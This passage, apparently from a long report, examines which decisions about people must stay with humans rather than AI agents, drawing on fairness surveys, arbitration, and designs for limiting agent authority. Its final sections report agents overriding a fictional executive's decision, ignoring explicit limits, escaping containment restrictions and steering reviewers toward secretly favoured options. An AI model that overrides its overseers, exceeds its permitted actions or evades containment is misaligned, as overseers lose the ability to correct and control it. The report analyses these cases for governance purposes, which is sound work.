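If the woman who was in hospital says that the agent treated her unfairly, she may mean that she expects it to make more mistakes, that nobody listened to her, or that no human decided her case. Better software might reduce the mistakes, and a chance to explain her case to the agent might address the second complaint, so only the wish for a human decision requires a caseworker.

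Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, partly separated these complaints. Their American participants read about a man who lost his case before either a human or an algorithm. In different versions, he sought bail, a refund for a camera, or a light sentence for manslaughter. The researchers also varied whether he had a hearing and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

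| Change in the procedure | Effect on the rating, first experiment (1,710 people, all three cases) | Effect on the rating, second experiment (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

Fairness ratings differed by about half a point between human and algorithm. The type of case mattered more. Participants rated the sentencing procedure more than a point fairer than the refund procedure, whether a human or an algorithm decided.

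In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. This raised the fairness rating, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a hearing before a human. A hearing therefore doesn't close the gap if the human judge offers one too. Chen and colleagues closed it by comparing unequal procedures. An algorithm that gave a hearing and an interpretable decision was rated about as fair as a human who gave neither. The two gains in the table, 0.287 and 0.295, add up to 0.582, almost exactly what the algorithm lost by not being human. An office that can't afford human hearings might reasonably choose such an algorithm, but a claimant who could have both a caseworker and a hearing would probably think that fairer still.

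The experiments also tried to hold accuracy constant by describing both judges as highly competent. In the bail case, for instance, participants read that either could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy". They still expected the algorithm to make more mistakes. In the second experiment, the researchers estimated how much of the gap came from each of four beliefs:

- the algorithm is less accurate (29.3%);
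- it considers the facts less thoroughly (27.3%);
- it understands John's perspective less well (12.0%);
- it gives him less chance to speak (2.0%).

These shares add up to about 71%. The rest may come from the absence of a human decision-maker, or from something the researchers didn't ask about, such as a fear of software faults. The figures are rough because they assume that nothing unmeasured shaped both people's beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings, which nobody can check. Chen and colleagues conclude that they found no irreducible advantage for human judges. Their results suggest that most of the gap could shrink if people came to trust the machine's work. But the unexplained part, less than a fifth of a point, could reflect some people valuing a human judge for its own sake.

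Other researchers controlled accuracy more strictly by showing people identical predictions, with identical mistakes, and saying they came from either a model or an analyst. People consistently thought the model's predictions were less fair, and the difference tended to be larger when the mistakes were biased against a group. Differences in actual accuracy can't explain this result, although people may still have expected the model to do worse in other cases.

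### Who minds, and about which decisions

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Each participant read about one kind of decision and rated how acceptable it would be for people to make it and how acceptable it would be for an automated system to make it.

| Decision | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
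|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for humans was strong for mortgages and jobs, with rank-biserial correlations of 0.59 and 0.57. (0 means no overall preference, and 1 means that everyone with a preference chose the human.) It was weak for prison sentences, at 0.17, and not significant for insurance. The preference was therefore not strongest for the gravest decisions, which defenders of the dignity argument most want to reserve for humans. Fewer than half of the participants accepted decisions about prison, whether a human or a machine made them. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, too, the gap was not significantly larger for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera.

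Participants valued people for their compassion and for looking beyond the numbers. They also worried about people's prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas, and some liked the machine because it would take emotion out of the decision. Most of these reasons concern who would judge better, so they don't show how many people would still want a human if the machine judged better.

Bosri and colleagues also asked some participants to choose between accuracy and freedom from bias in an automated system. In each of the four scenarios, between 68% and 80% preferred a more accurate but biased system. The example of bias was favouring brunettes, though, and people might answer differently about a system that favoured white applicants.

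Evidence is mixed on whether people who expect human judges to be biased against them prefer a machine. Early results summarised for a seminar by ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, suggest that Black participants saw a smaller fairness gap between human and robot courts than white participants did. In Bosri and colleagues' survey, however, people from minority groups were less willing than others to accept automated prison decisions, though the difference was only just significant and was one of several the researchers tested. The two results are compatible, because a Black defendant may distrust both judges and software that has learned from judges' past decisions.

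*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the study in the ACLE summary. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Adding a human to the algorithm eliminated the fairness gap, even when that person barely reviewed the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

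Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found much the same. Their participants thought AI judges less fair than human ones, both in their procedure and in how respectfully they treat people. The second measure, called "interactional" fairness, is closer to the dignity argument than a general rating of fairness is. Participants rated decisions by a human and an AI together about as highly as purely human ones.

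### What a feeling of disrespect can prove

Whether people mind how they are treated does not settle whether they have been wronged. A woman brought up to believe that her husband should decide everything may be content in a marriage where nobody asks what she wants, and still be wronged. A man who resented appearing before a female judge in 1950 may have been sincere, but the court did not owe him a male one. So even if every claimant disliked the agent, someone would still have to argue that the dislike was justified. Susienka could also still say that the claimants had lost something if none of them disliked it.

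People's attitudes are better evidence of disrespect when the disrespect depends on convention. Turning one's back on a speaker is rude largely because people take it that way. If most claimants take a machine decision as a sign that they aren't worth an official's time, an office that knows this and uses the agent anyway may be slighting them. But that wrong could disappear as people got used to machines, just as few customers now feel slighted by a cash machine. To test Weizenbaum's fear about how patients would come to see themselves, researchers would have to study people who had spent months in treatment with a machine, because reading a short story about John Smith can't produce such a change.

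Courts also have a practical reason to care whether people think machine judges are fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair. Believing that machine judges are unfair could therefore make people less willing to obey the law, even if the belief is false.

But defenders of the dignity argument should be careful about citing these surveys. The people who rated algorithms as less fair were mostly satisfied once a human took a brief look. By that standard, a benefits office could make its agent acceptable by having a caseworker glance at each file, much as Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing" in their 2026 study. Participants may have assumed that even a hurried reviewer would notice a serious mistake, which is often untrue, or they may have valued the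 human as a symbol. Either way, their approval doesn't show that anyone considered the defendant.

A more useful study would recruit people with real benefit claims, tell them the error rates and give everyone the same chance to object. Researchers could then ask them how much extra risk of error, such as the benefits office's five percentage points, they would accept in order to have a caseworker.

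### Whether someone may choose the machine

Suppose a roofer and a homeowner disagree about a $20,000 bill, and both want a machine to settle it by tomorrow. It is hard to see why their dignity would be a reason to forbid this. They could lawfully settle the dispute by tossing a coin, which involves no judgement at all, and using a machine that reads their documents and weighs their arguments is hardly more insulting. If respect means treating people as capable of running their own lives, it is also a reason to let them choose.

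Some people think a person cannot waive their own dignity. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on dwarf-throwing, a nightclub entertainment in which customers threw a man of short stature onto a mattress. The performer, Manuel Wackenheim, had agreed to it and wanted to keep his job. The court held that respect for human dignity was part of public order, so his consent did not matter. He later argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that dignity consisted in having work, and he lost that case too.

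One defence of that ruling is the message the show conveyed about other people of short stature. A machine's private decision on a roofing bill carries no such message. Kant also thought that people must not treat themselves merely as a means, but the roofer isn't doing so when he uses a machine to get paid. The dignity argument needs a reason beyond the roofer's own interests to override his choice. Susienka offers one when she worries about what judges and citizens lose when they stop practising moral judgement. Using machines for a few roofing disputes would do little damage of that kind, but moving most court cases to them might do a great deal.

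The law already limits which cases people can take away from the courts. A roofer can agree to have a private arbitrator settle a dispute, but a man charged with burglary can't, because the public also has an interest in who sentences him. Consent is also not enough when the decision affects someone who hasn't given it. Two parents might both want a quick machine ruling on custody, but their daughter would have to live with the result.

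### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, has offered an "AI arbitrator" since November 2025. It handles disputes between two parties who submit only documents, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

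Despite the name, the parties do not give up a human decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process as follows:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence.
2. The system summarises this material, and the parties correct the summaries or comment on them.
3. It prepares an analysis of the main issues, which a human arbitrator reviews.
4. It drafts an award.
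5. The human arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues the award.

The American Arbitration Association says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the award and the accountability for it belong to the human. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke agrees, and in *The AI Arbitrator* calls the system "a supervised workflow" rather than a robot judge.

The parties do give up an arbitrator who reaches a view before seeing the machine's draft award. They never see that draft or the analysis behind it, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or simply signed it. Before agreeing, they have good reason to ask how often arbitrators change the result and how long they spend on a case. In return, the parties can correct the system's account of their case before anyone decides it, which would have helped the woman who was in hospital.

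The association claims that the system cuts costs by at least 35% and finishes cases 20–25% faster. Both parties have to agree to use it, and otherwise the case goes through ordinary arbitration. Many parties to construction disputes are companies, which have no dignity in Kant's sense. For both reasons, the AI arbitrator is an easy case for waiver, and it would remain fairly easy if the association removed the human and the parties still agreed.

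The association plans to extend the system to other industries, other kinds of case and larger claims, and consent would be more doubtful in some of these. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's camera story, the shop's terms of sale required John to take any dispute to arbitration. If such terms also named an AI arbitrator, buying the camera would have counted as agreeing to it.

### Choosing because the queue is too long

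The benefits claimant may have less choice than the roofer. Suppose the agent can review her case today, but a caseworker can't see her for seven months, and the office will pay her nothing until her case is reviewed. She will probably choose the agent, but this shows only that she needs the money. If a caseworker could see her within two weeks and the office paid her while she waited, choosing the agent would be much stronger evidence of what she wanted.

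The Nation (2026) harshly criticizes promoters who offer AI as justice for people who can't afford a lawyer or wait for a court. The danger is that wealthier people keep human judges and everyone else gets machines. But banning the machines would not shorten the wait, and a person facing it without a lawyer may gain a lot from a quick and accurate ruling. Her complaint is mainly against the office that left her with such poor options.

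Other people's choices can also make the queue longer. A caseworker can properly review about 500 cases a year. When 6,000 of the 10,000 claimants choose the agent, the office needs eight caseworkers for the other 4,000. If it keeps only five to save money, 1,500 people are still waiting at the end of the year, and someone who joins the queue then will wait about seven months. More claimants will choose the agent the following year, and the office can cite their choices as a reason to cut more caseworkers.

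In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat defends a qualified right under which people would have alternatives to automated systems and ways to challenge them. For the benefits office, a real alternative would mean a caseworker available at no extra cost and within a fixed time, with payments continuing until the decision. The office would also have to tell claimants how often the agent and the caseworkers make mistakes, and it could not penalize anyone for refusing the agent. A claimant who chose the agent on those terms would have freely waived a human decision, and the office would not wrong her by respecting her choice.

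## Which decisions to reserve, and what that means for AI agents

A claimant can waive a human decision only if the office owed her one, so someone has to determine which decisions a human must make. Writers have proposed at least five tests: whether the decision is irreversible, whether it uses coercive power, whether it affects a basic right, whether it needs moral judgement, and whether the person deciding already has a duty of care. The tests often give conflicting results, and all of them are harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent's work isn't clearly divided into separate decisions.

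### The Non-Delegable Core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combines four of these tests. The paper is about "digital statecraft", meaning how states govern digital systems and use them to govern. Its "never" rule, the Non-Delegable Core, covers government decisions that a human must make however capable algorithms become. These decisions involve fundamental rights, coercive power or irreversible consequences, or need a moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human has to be present in the act of deciding, so reviewing the machine's output afterwards is not enough.

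Their reason is accountability, which requires that the public be able to trace a decision to a person whom others can overrule, punish or remove. Engin and colleagues take no position on whether people judge better than machines, and their objection doesn't depend on the answer. They even expect better machines to make the problem worse, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is nearly always right.

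One objection is that when a machine applies rules people wrote, people have already made the decision. Engin and colleagues answer that the core consists of decisions that no rule can settle in advance. But this answer fits only the fourth test, the need for moral judgement. A speeding fine is coercive, yet a legislature can specify it completely, down to the speed and the amount. Either people must decide every speeding fine individually, which few would accept, or coercion alone is not enough to put a decision in the core. Engin and colleagues add to the uncertainty in their conclusion, where they leave out moral judgement and say the core does not apply unless a fundamental right, coercive power or an irreversible consequence is at stake. The core would be easier to defend if it included only decisions that need moral judgement and also have one of the other three features.

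The objection Engin and colleagues consider strongest is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that it improves the system's decisions without making anyone answerable for them. They also reject using a second AI system to check the first, because the chain of authority would still not end with a person. These replies are persuasive when no official is involved, but weaker when an official truly reconsiders each contested case, because the official can then answer for the result even though the agent first reached it alone.

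The test of an existing duty of care is not part of the core. It comes from arguments like Susienka's about doctors and judges.

### Five decisions under five tests

Suppose a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, a warehouse dismisses a packer for lateness, a benefits office refuses a disability claim, a bank refuses a loan, and a transplant service offers a kidney to someone else on the waiting list.

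| Decision | Irreversible? | Coercive? | Basic right? | Moral judgement? | Duty of care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole refused | Yes, for the time lost | Yes | Yes (liberty), though disputed | Yes | Weak |
| Packer dismissed | Rarely | No | Partly | Often | Partly |
| Benefit refused | Rarely | Disputed | Yes, in many countries | Often | Weak |
| Loan refused | No | No | No | Rarely | No |
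| Kidney offered to someone else | Yes, if the patient dies waiting | No | Yes (life) | Mostly in writing the rule | Yes |

Some of these entries are open to argument. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that a prisoner has no constitutional right to release before a valid sentence ends, but refusing him parole still keeps him in prison. A benefits office doesn't force a claimant to do anything when it refuses her claim, though she can't take it to another government. An employer's duty to keep a packer safe at work doesn't include a duty to keep employing him.

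No two tests select the same decisions. A legislature that reserved every decision meeting at least one test would reserve all of these except the loan. If it required all five, it would reserve none, since even parole falls short on duty of care. Yet *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that Article 22 restricts automatic loan refusals too. Article 22's "similarly significant" standard depends only on how much a decision affects someone, and is easier to meet than any of the five tests.

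The kidney is the hardest case for the tests, because the result may be fatal and irreversibility therefore seems to require a human. But in Britain and the United States, software already ranks patients by published rules, and doctors then decide whether to accept the organ for the patient at the top. Few people on the list would want a surgeon to choose among them out of compassion. Each doctor also owes a duty of care to her own patients, which is a reason not to let her choose between them and somebody else's. The moral question is how to weigh years of waiting against years of life gained, and people can settle that publicly before any particular kidney becomes available.

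Irreversibility is therefore a poor guide to whether a human should decide, but a good guide to when a human has to be involved. An appeal can't give a prisoner back six months, so if he is entitled to a human decision-maker, that person must consider his case before the decision takes effect. A benefits office can keep paying a claimant until an official has heard her appeal, so a human need not be involved before then. For deciding whether a human is needed at all, the best of the five tests is whether the case requires a moral judgement about the individual. By that test, humans should decide parole, most disability refusals and the dismissal of a packer who may have had a good excuse, while the loan application and the allocation of the kidney can be left to rules that people have made.

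However, an office could avoid this test by writing cruder rules. If the rules say that any missed assessment counts as a refusal to cooperate, the agent has no judgement to make about the woman who was in hospital. The rights test is useful here, because a legislature should have to justify applying a blunt rule to someone's only income.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) sorts decisions by risk instead. In its middle tier, AI may propose decisions under mandatory human supervision. In the highest tier, which includes surgical robots and autonomous weapons, a human decides and AI only provides support. This scheme is simple to administer. But if risk includes the chance of error, a decision could move down a tier as machines become more accurate, so the scheme would not permanently reserve any decision for humans.

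### Finding the decision in an agent's work

Suppose a company asks a personnel agent to reduce lateness among 40 laboratory technicians. One of them starts at ten because his supervisor agreed to it by text message.

1. **Thursday, 9:00.** The agent collects the door records, which show 23 late arrivals. It doesn't look for text messages.
2. **9:02.** It ranks the technicians by reliability and puts him 39th.
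3. **9:03.** It drafts a formal warning and sends it to his manager for approval.
4. **9:04.** The company restricts the accounts of staff facing discipline, so the agent revokes his access to the laboratory's systems.
5. **Monday.** The manager reads about a man who is always late and has recorded no work since Thursday. She dismisses him.

A company that reserves only the dismissal for a human reserves very little. The manager made the dismissal, and formally no machine decided anything important. But the technician could no longer do his job from Thursday, four days before the manager considered his case, and by locking him out the agent also created some of the evidence against him. To reach a different result, she would have had to doubt an accurate door record and search for messages that nobody had mentioned.

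Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified this problem in Article 22 before companies had agents like this one. They argue that automated steps early in a process can foreclose the outcome despite human input later, and that it is often unclear where to locate the decision. They also ask whether an effect is significant because of what might happen or only because of what does happen. This matters for any list of reserved refusals, since nobody knows that a review will end in a refusal until someone or something has done most of the work. Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review of their article in Jotwell gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer would be willing to pay. The estimate may shape what a person decides about her insurance or housing, yet it escapes Article 22 because a person makes the final decision. (The SCHUFA ruling later narrowed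 this gap.)

A Dutch court faced a similar question about SyRI, a government system that linked official data to find possible welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court thought submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect on them, but no legal effect. The court declined to rule on whether this made it an automated decision under Article 22, but still counted the effect when it considered whether the SyRI law violated the right to private life. This approach seems sensible for the personnel agent too, because the technician can have a complaint about the ranking even if the ranking isn't the decision.

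A manager who sees only the finished warning would also have trouble finding the mistake. In an experiment in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work. In one task, the agent read a set of existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old ones before it updated a spreadsheet. The error was hard to detect from the final output, but a display of the agent's workflow showed the missing connection. The technician's manager has a worse problem, because a workflow display would show her the records the agent collected but not the text messages it never looked for.

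Other agents can do some of the checking. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a hiring scenario in which "guard agents" detect that gender may have influenced a ranking. They pass the case to a recruiter, who picks the better-qualified candidate. This lets a human intervene before the ranking is final, but only when a guard agent detects a problem. The scenario illustrates the design but doesn't show that it works.

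Some unfairness occurs before candidates are ranked. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) proposes ways to measure it in simulated hiring committees of AI agents, such as checking whether the agents' requests for further investigation burden some groups more than others. A personnel agent might demand medical notes from one technician and accept another's word. If both kept their jobs, a rule about dismissals would not apply.

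Small decisions can also add up. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) considers an agent that manages people and other AI systems, and warns that it might keep giving one group the tasks that help careers. Nobody would reserve the decision about who runs a single experiment, but a year of such decisions may settle who gets promoted. Engin and colleagues include a second level in their Non-Delegable Core for patterns like this, though their main example is content moderation on social media. They want an institution that watches the whole pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a human in each decision.

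### Building a reservation into an agent

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that developers bury decisions about an agent's authority in its prompts, tools and runtime settings. They want teams to write these decisions down as requirements, with graduated levels of authority and a way for people to take back control. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that accountable humans must settle in advance which decisions are non-delegable. The agent must not settle this while it works. For the personnel agent, a written policy might look like this:

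| Type of action | The agent's authority |
|---|---|
| Collect attendance records | May act, but must list the sources it searched |
| Rank staff | May act only for a purpose that a manager has approved |
| Draft a warning | May draft, but the technician replies before anyone issues it |
| Revoke access | Must wait for a named person, except in a security emergency |
| Dismiss | Has no tool for doing this |

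The chance to reply helps the technician most, because he knows about the text messages. If the agent waits for a named person before revoking his access, it can't punish him while the company is still finding out what happened.

Reserving types of action is stricter than telling an agent to be careful. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action is inside if it meets four conditions, which concern its meaning, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must pass the matter on or do nothing. Often an agent can only estimate whether the conditions hold, so a second version of the envelope requires more confidence for more severe actions. In simplified form, the agent may act if:

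confidence that all four conditions hold ≥ threshold for an action of this severity

A 99% confidence threshold for dismissal would be a rule about accuracy, because an agent that was 99.5% confident could still dismiss the technician. To make dismissal non-delegable, the company would have to set the threshold above 100% or simply put dismissal outside the envelope.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a different kind of limit to AI in humanitarian aid. Its system ranks households and builds a queue for people to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person judges each case and can veto the ranking. Nowak trained the model only on a synthetic population. He also compared its scores with four real household surveys, but that doesn't test how reviewers would use the queue. He wants this limit partly because such systems make errors. A machine-learning programme in Togo missed 53%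 of eligible households in its rural evaluation, although the government's geographic alternatives would have missed 55–67%. He also wants the final decision to belong to a human whom people can ask "why?", and that reason would remain even if predictions improved.

But a queue can deny people aid without anyone deciding to reject them. If 1,000 households need aid, there is money for 300, and reviewers start at the top, the household in 900th place gets nothing and no human looks at its file. Binns and Veale also warn that human input can be adequate in general while some people get none. The rule works much better in a benefits office that keeps paying claimants until someone reaches their files, because then waiting does them little harm. Where waiting means going without, the agency should at least have reviewers examine some files from the bottom of the queue and tell people how far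 down the reviewers got.

An organisation also needs to know whether its limits hold. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, deal with this for AI companies, which are letting agents do more and more of their research. The decisions they want to protect are about matters such as large training runs and the release of new models, rather than about individual people, but the method carries over. They propose that companies disclose:

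- a list of the decisions they reserve for humans;
- how often their staff override deliberately flawed proposals from agents;
- every instance in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

Testing reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals addresses token review. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring. They compare their method with airport security, where American officials project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A benefits office should also have to report its agent's unauthorised decisions, which a count of human signatures can't reveal. For example, if the agent stopped 30 payments before any caseworker had decided, the office should have to disclose this, even if all 30 decisions were correct.

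### An agent for its user and an agent about someone else

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examines what people want from their own AI agents. Participants distinguished how much work an agent should do from who should keep authority over important decisions. The paper suggests letting users delegate the work and specify where the agent must ask for approval. This is mostly a question of what suits the user. If a man lets his agent choose his holiday and it books a dull hotel, he has not been denied a human judgement that someone owed him.

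The dignity argument mainly concerns third parties. A landlord's agent might read 60 applications for a flat and reject 55. The landlord can give the agent as much authority as he likes over his own affairs, but the applicants never agreed to its use, and he can't consent for them. Approval settings designed for the landlord would protect applicants only if the law required him to turn the settings on.

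Advance care planning is harder to classify. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores AI agents that could help with decisions about a person's future medical care, and mentions the legal and ethical debate over how far a proxy's authority should extend. Suppose a woman spends months telling an agent what she would want, then falls into a coma. She can no longer correct the agent acting for her, and withdrawing treatment is irreversible. The agent could reasonably tell her doctor and family what she said. Letting it decide would be different from letting it choose a hotel, because she may have chosen it as a messenger without imagining her current situation. If she knowingly gave it the final word, the case for overruling her has to rest on the doctor's duty of care, as it does in the Vatican's teaching on treatment.

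### From a reserved list to a ban on building

Suppose everyone agreed that humans must decide about parole and dismissal. It would not follow that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, just as reserving surgery for surgeons doesn't mean that nobody should make knives. The argument for a ban needs more steps:

1. Humans must make certain decisions about people.
2. Nobody can reliably keep a general-purpose agent out of those decisions.
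3. Nobody should build a system that people can't reliably keep out of them.
4. Therefore, nobody should build fully autonomous general-purpose agents.

The second step is the extra factual premise. Mitchell and colleagues don't need it, because they argue against such agents on the basis of risk. The third step is also debatable, since a society might accept a few intrusions in return for what the agents can do, but it matters only if the second step is true.

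The personnel agent example gives some support to the second step. Nobody told the agent to suspend the technician, but it did so by applying an ordinary security rule. An agent with general access to a company's systems will encounter many rules like this, and nobody can list in advance every combination that amounts to a decision about someone.

Agents also sometimes ignore explicit limits. The Decoder reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic, instructions forbidding harmful behaviour reduced it in simulated scenarios but did not eliminate it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a later simulation in which Claude overrode a decision by a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, accepted that Claude's motives might have been ethical, but still called this "clearly an example of AI out of control". His worry fits the dignity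 argument because it doesn't depend on the agent having chosen badly.

Stopping an agent can take time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. A benefits agent that handled one case a minute could get through 150 in that time.

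Commercial pressure may weaken the limits even if the agent respects them. Pistillo and colleagues note that once most of a process is automated, the remaining human steps slow it down. They calculate that people at frontier AI companies review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At that rate, humans would look at no more than one of the benefits office's 10,000 reviews. A company that bars its agent from handling dismissals this year may allow it to next year because the managers take too long.

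However, there is also good evidence that developers can build useful agents with narrow limits, and at the end of 2025 most of them did. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 deployed systems it studied in detail followed a sequence of tasks set in advance. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than 10 steps before a human had to intervene. But a low number of steps is weak protection by itself, since the personnel agent locked the technician out in four. The findings are also a year old, and they concern what developers chose to build rather than whether they could restrain a more general agent.

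The strongest reply to the second step is that a limit need not depend on the agent's obedience. An agent without a password for the payroll system can't use it to stop anyone's wages, however it interprets its instructions. The law can also help. In many countries, a couple isn't married until an authorised person has conducted or registered the marriage. A legislature could similarly provide that a dismissal has no effect unless a named manager made it. The technician would then still be employed and owed his wages. This would not restore his access to the laboratory, but the company would gain little from letting the agent decide.

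Passwords offer less protection against an agent that can break into systems, and Pistillo and colleagues note that agents with strong hacking abilities have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. The second step is therefore most plausible for the systems that Mitchell and colleagues define as fully autonomous, which can write and run code beyond their developers' limits. It is much less plausible for a benefits agent with a fixed set of tools. But if nobody can keep an agent out of a payroll system, probably nobody can keep it out of a bank or a power station either, and those dangers are a reason not to build it whatever one thinks about dignity. The dignity argument adds an objection that applies even when the agent does no damage. If the agent broke into the payroll system and correctly restored wages that a manager had withheld, it would still have made a decision that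 belonged to a person.
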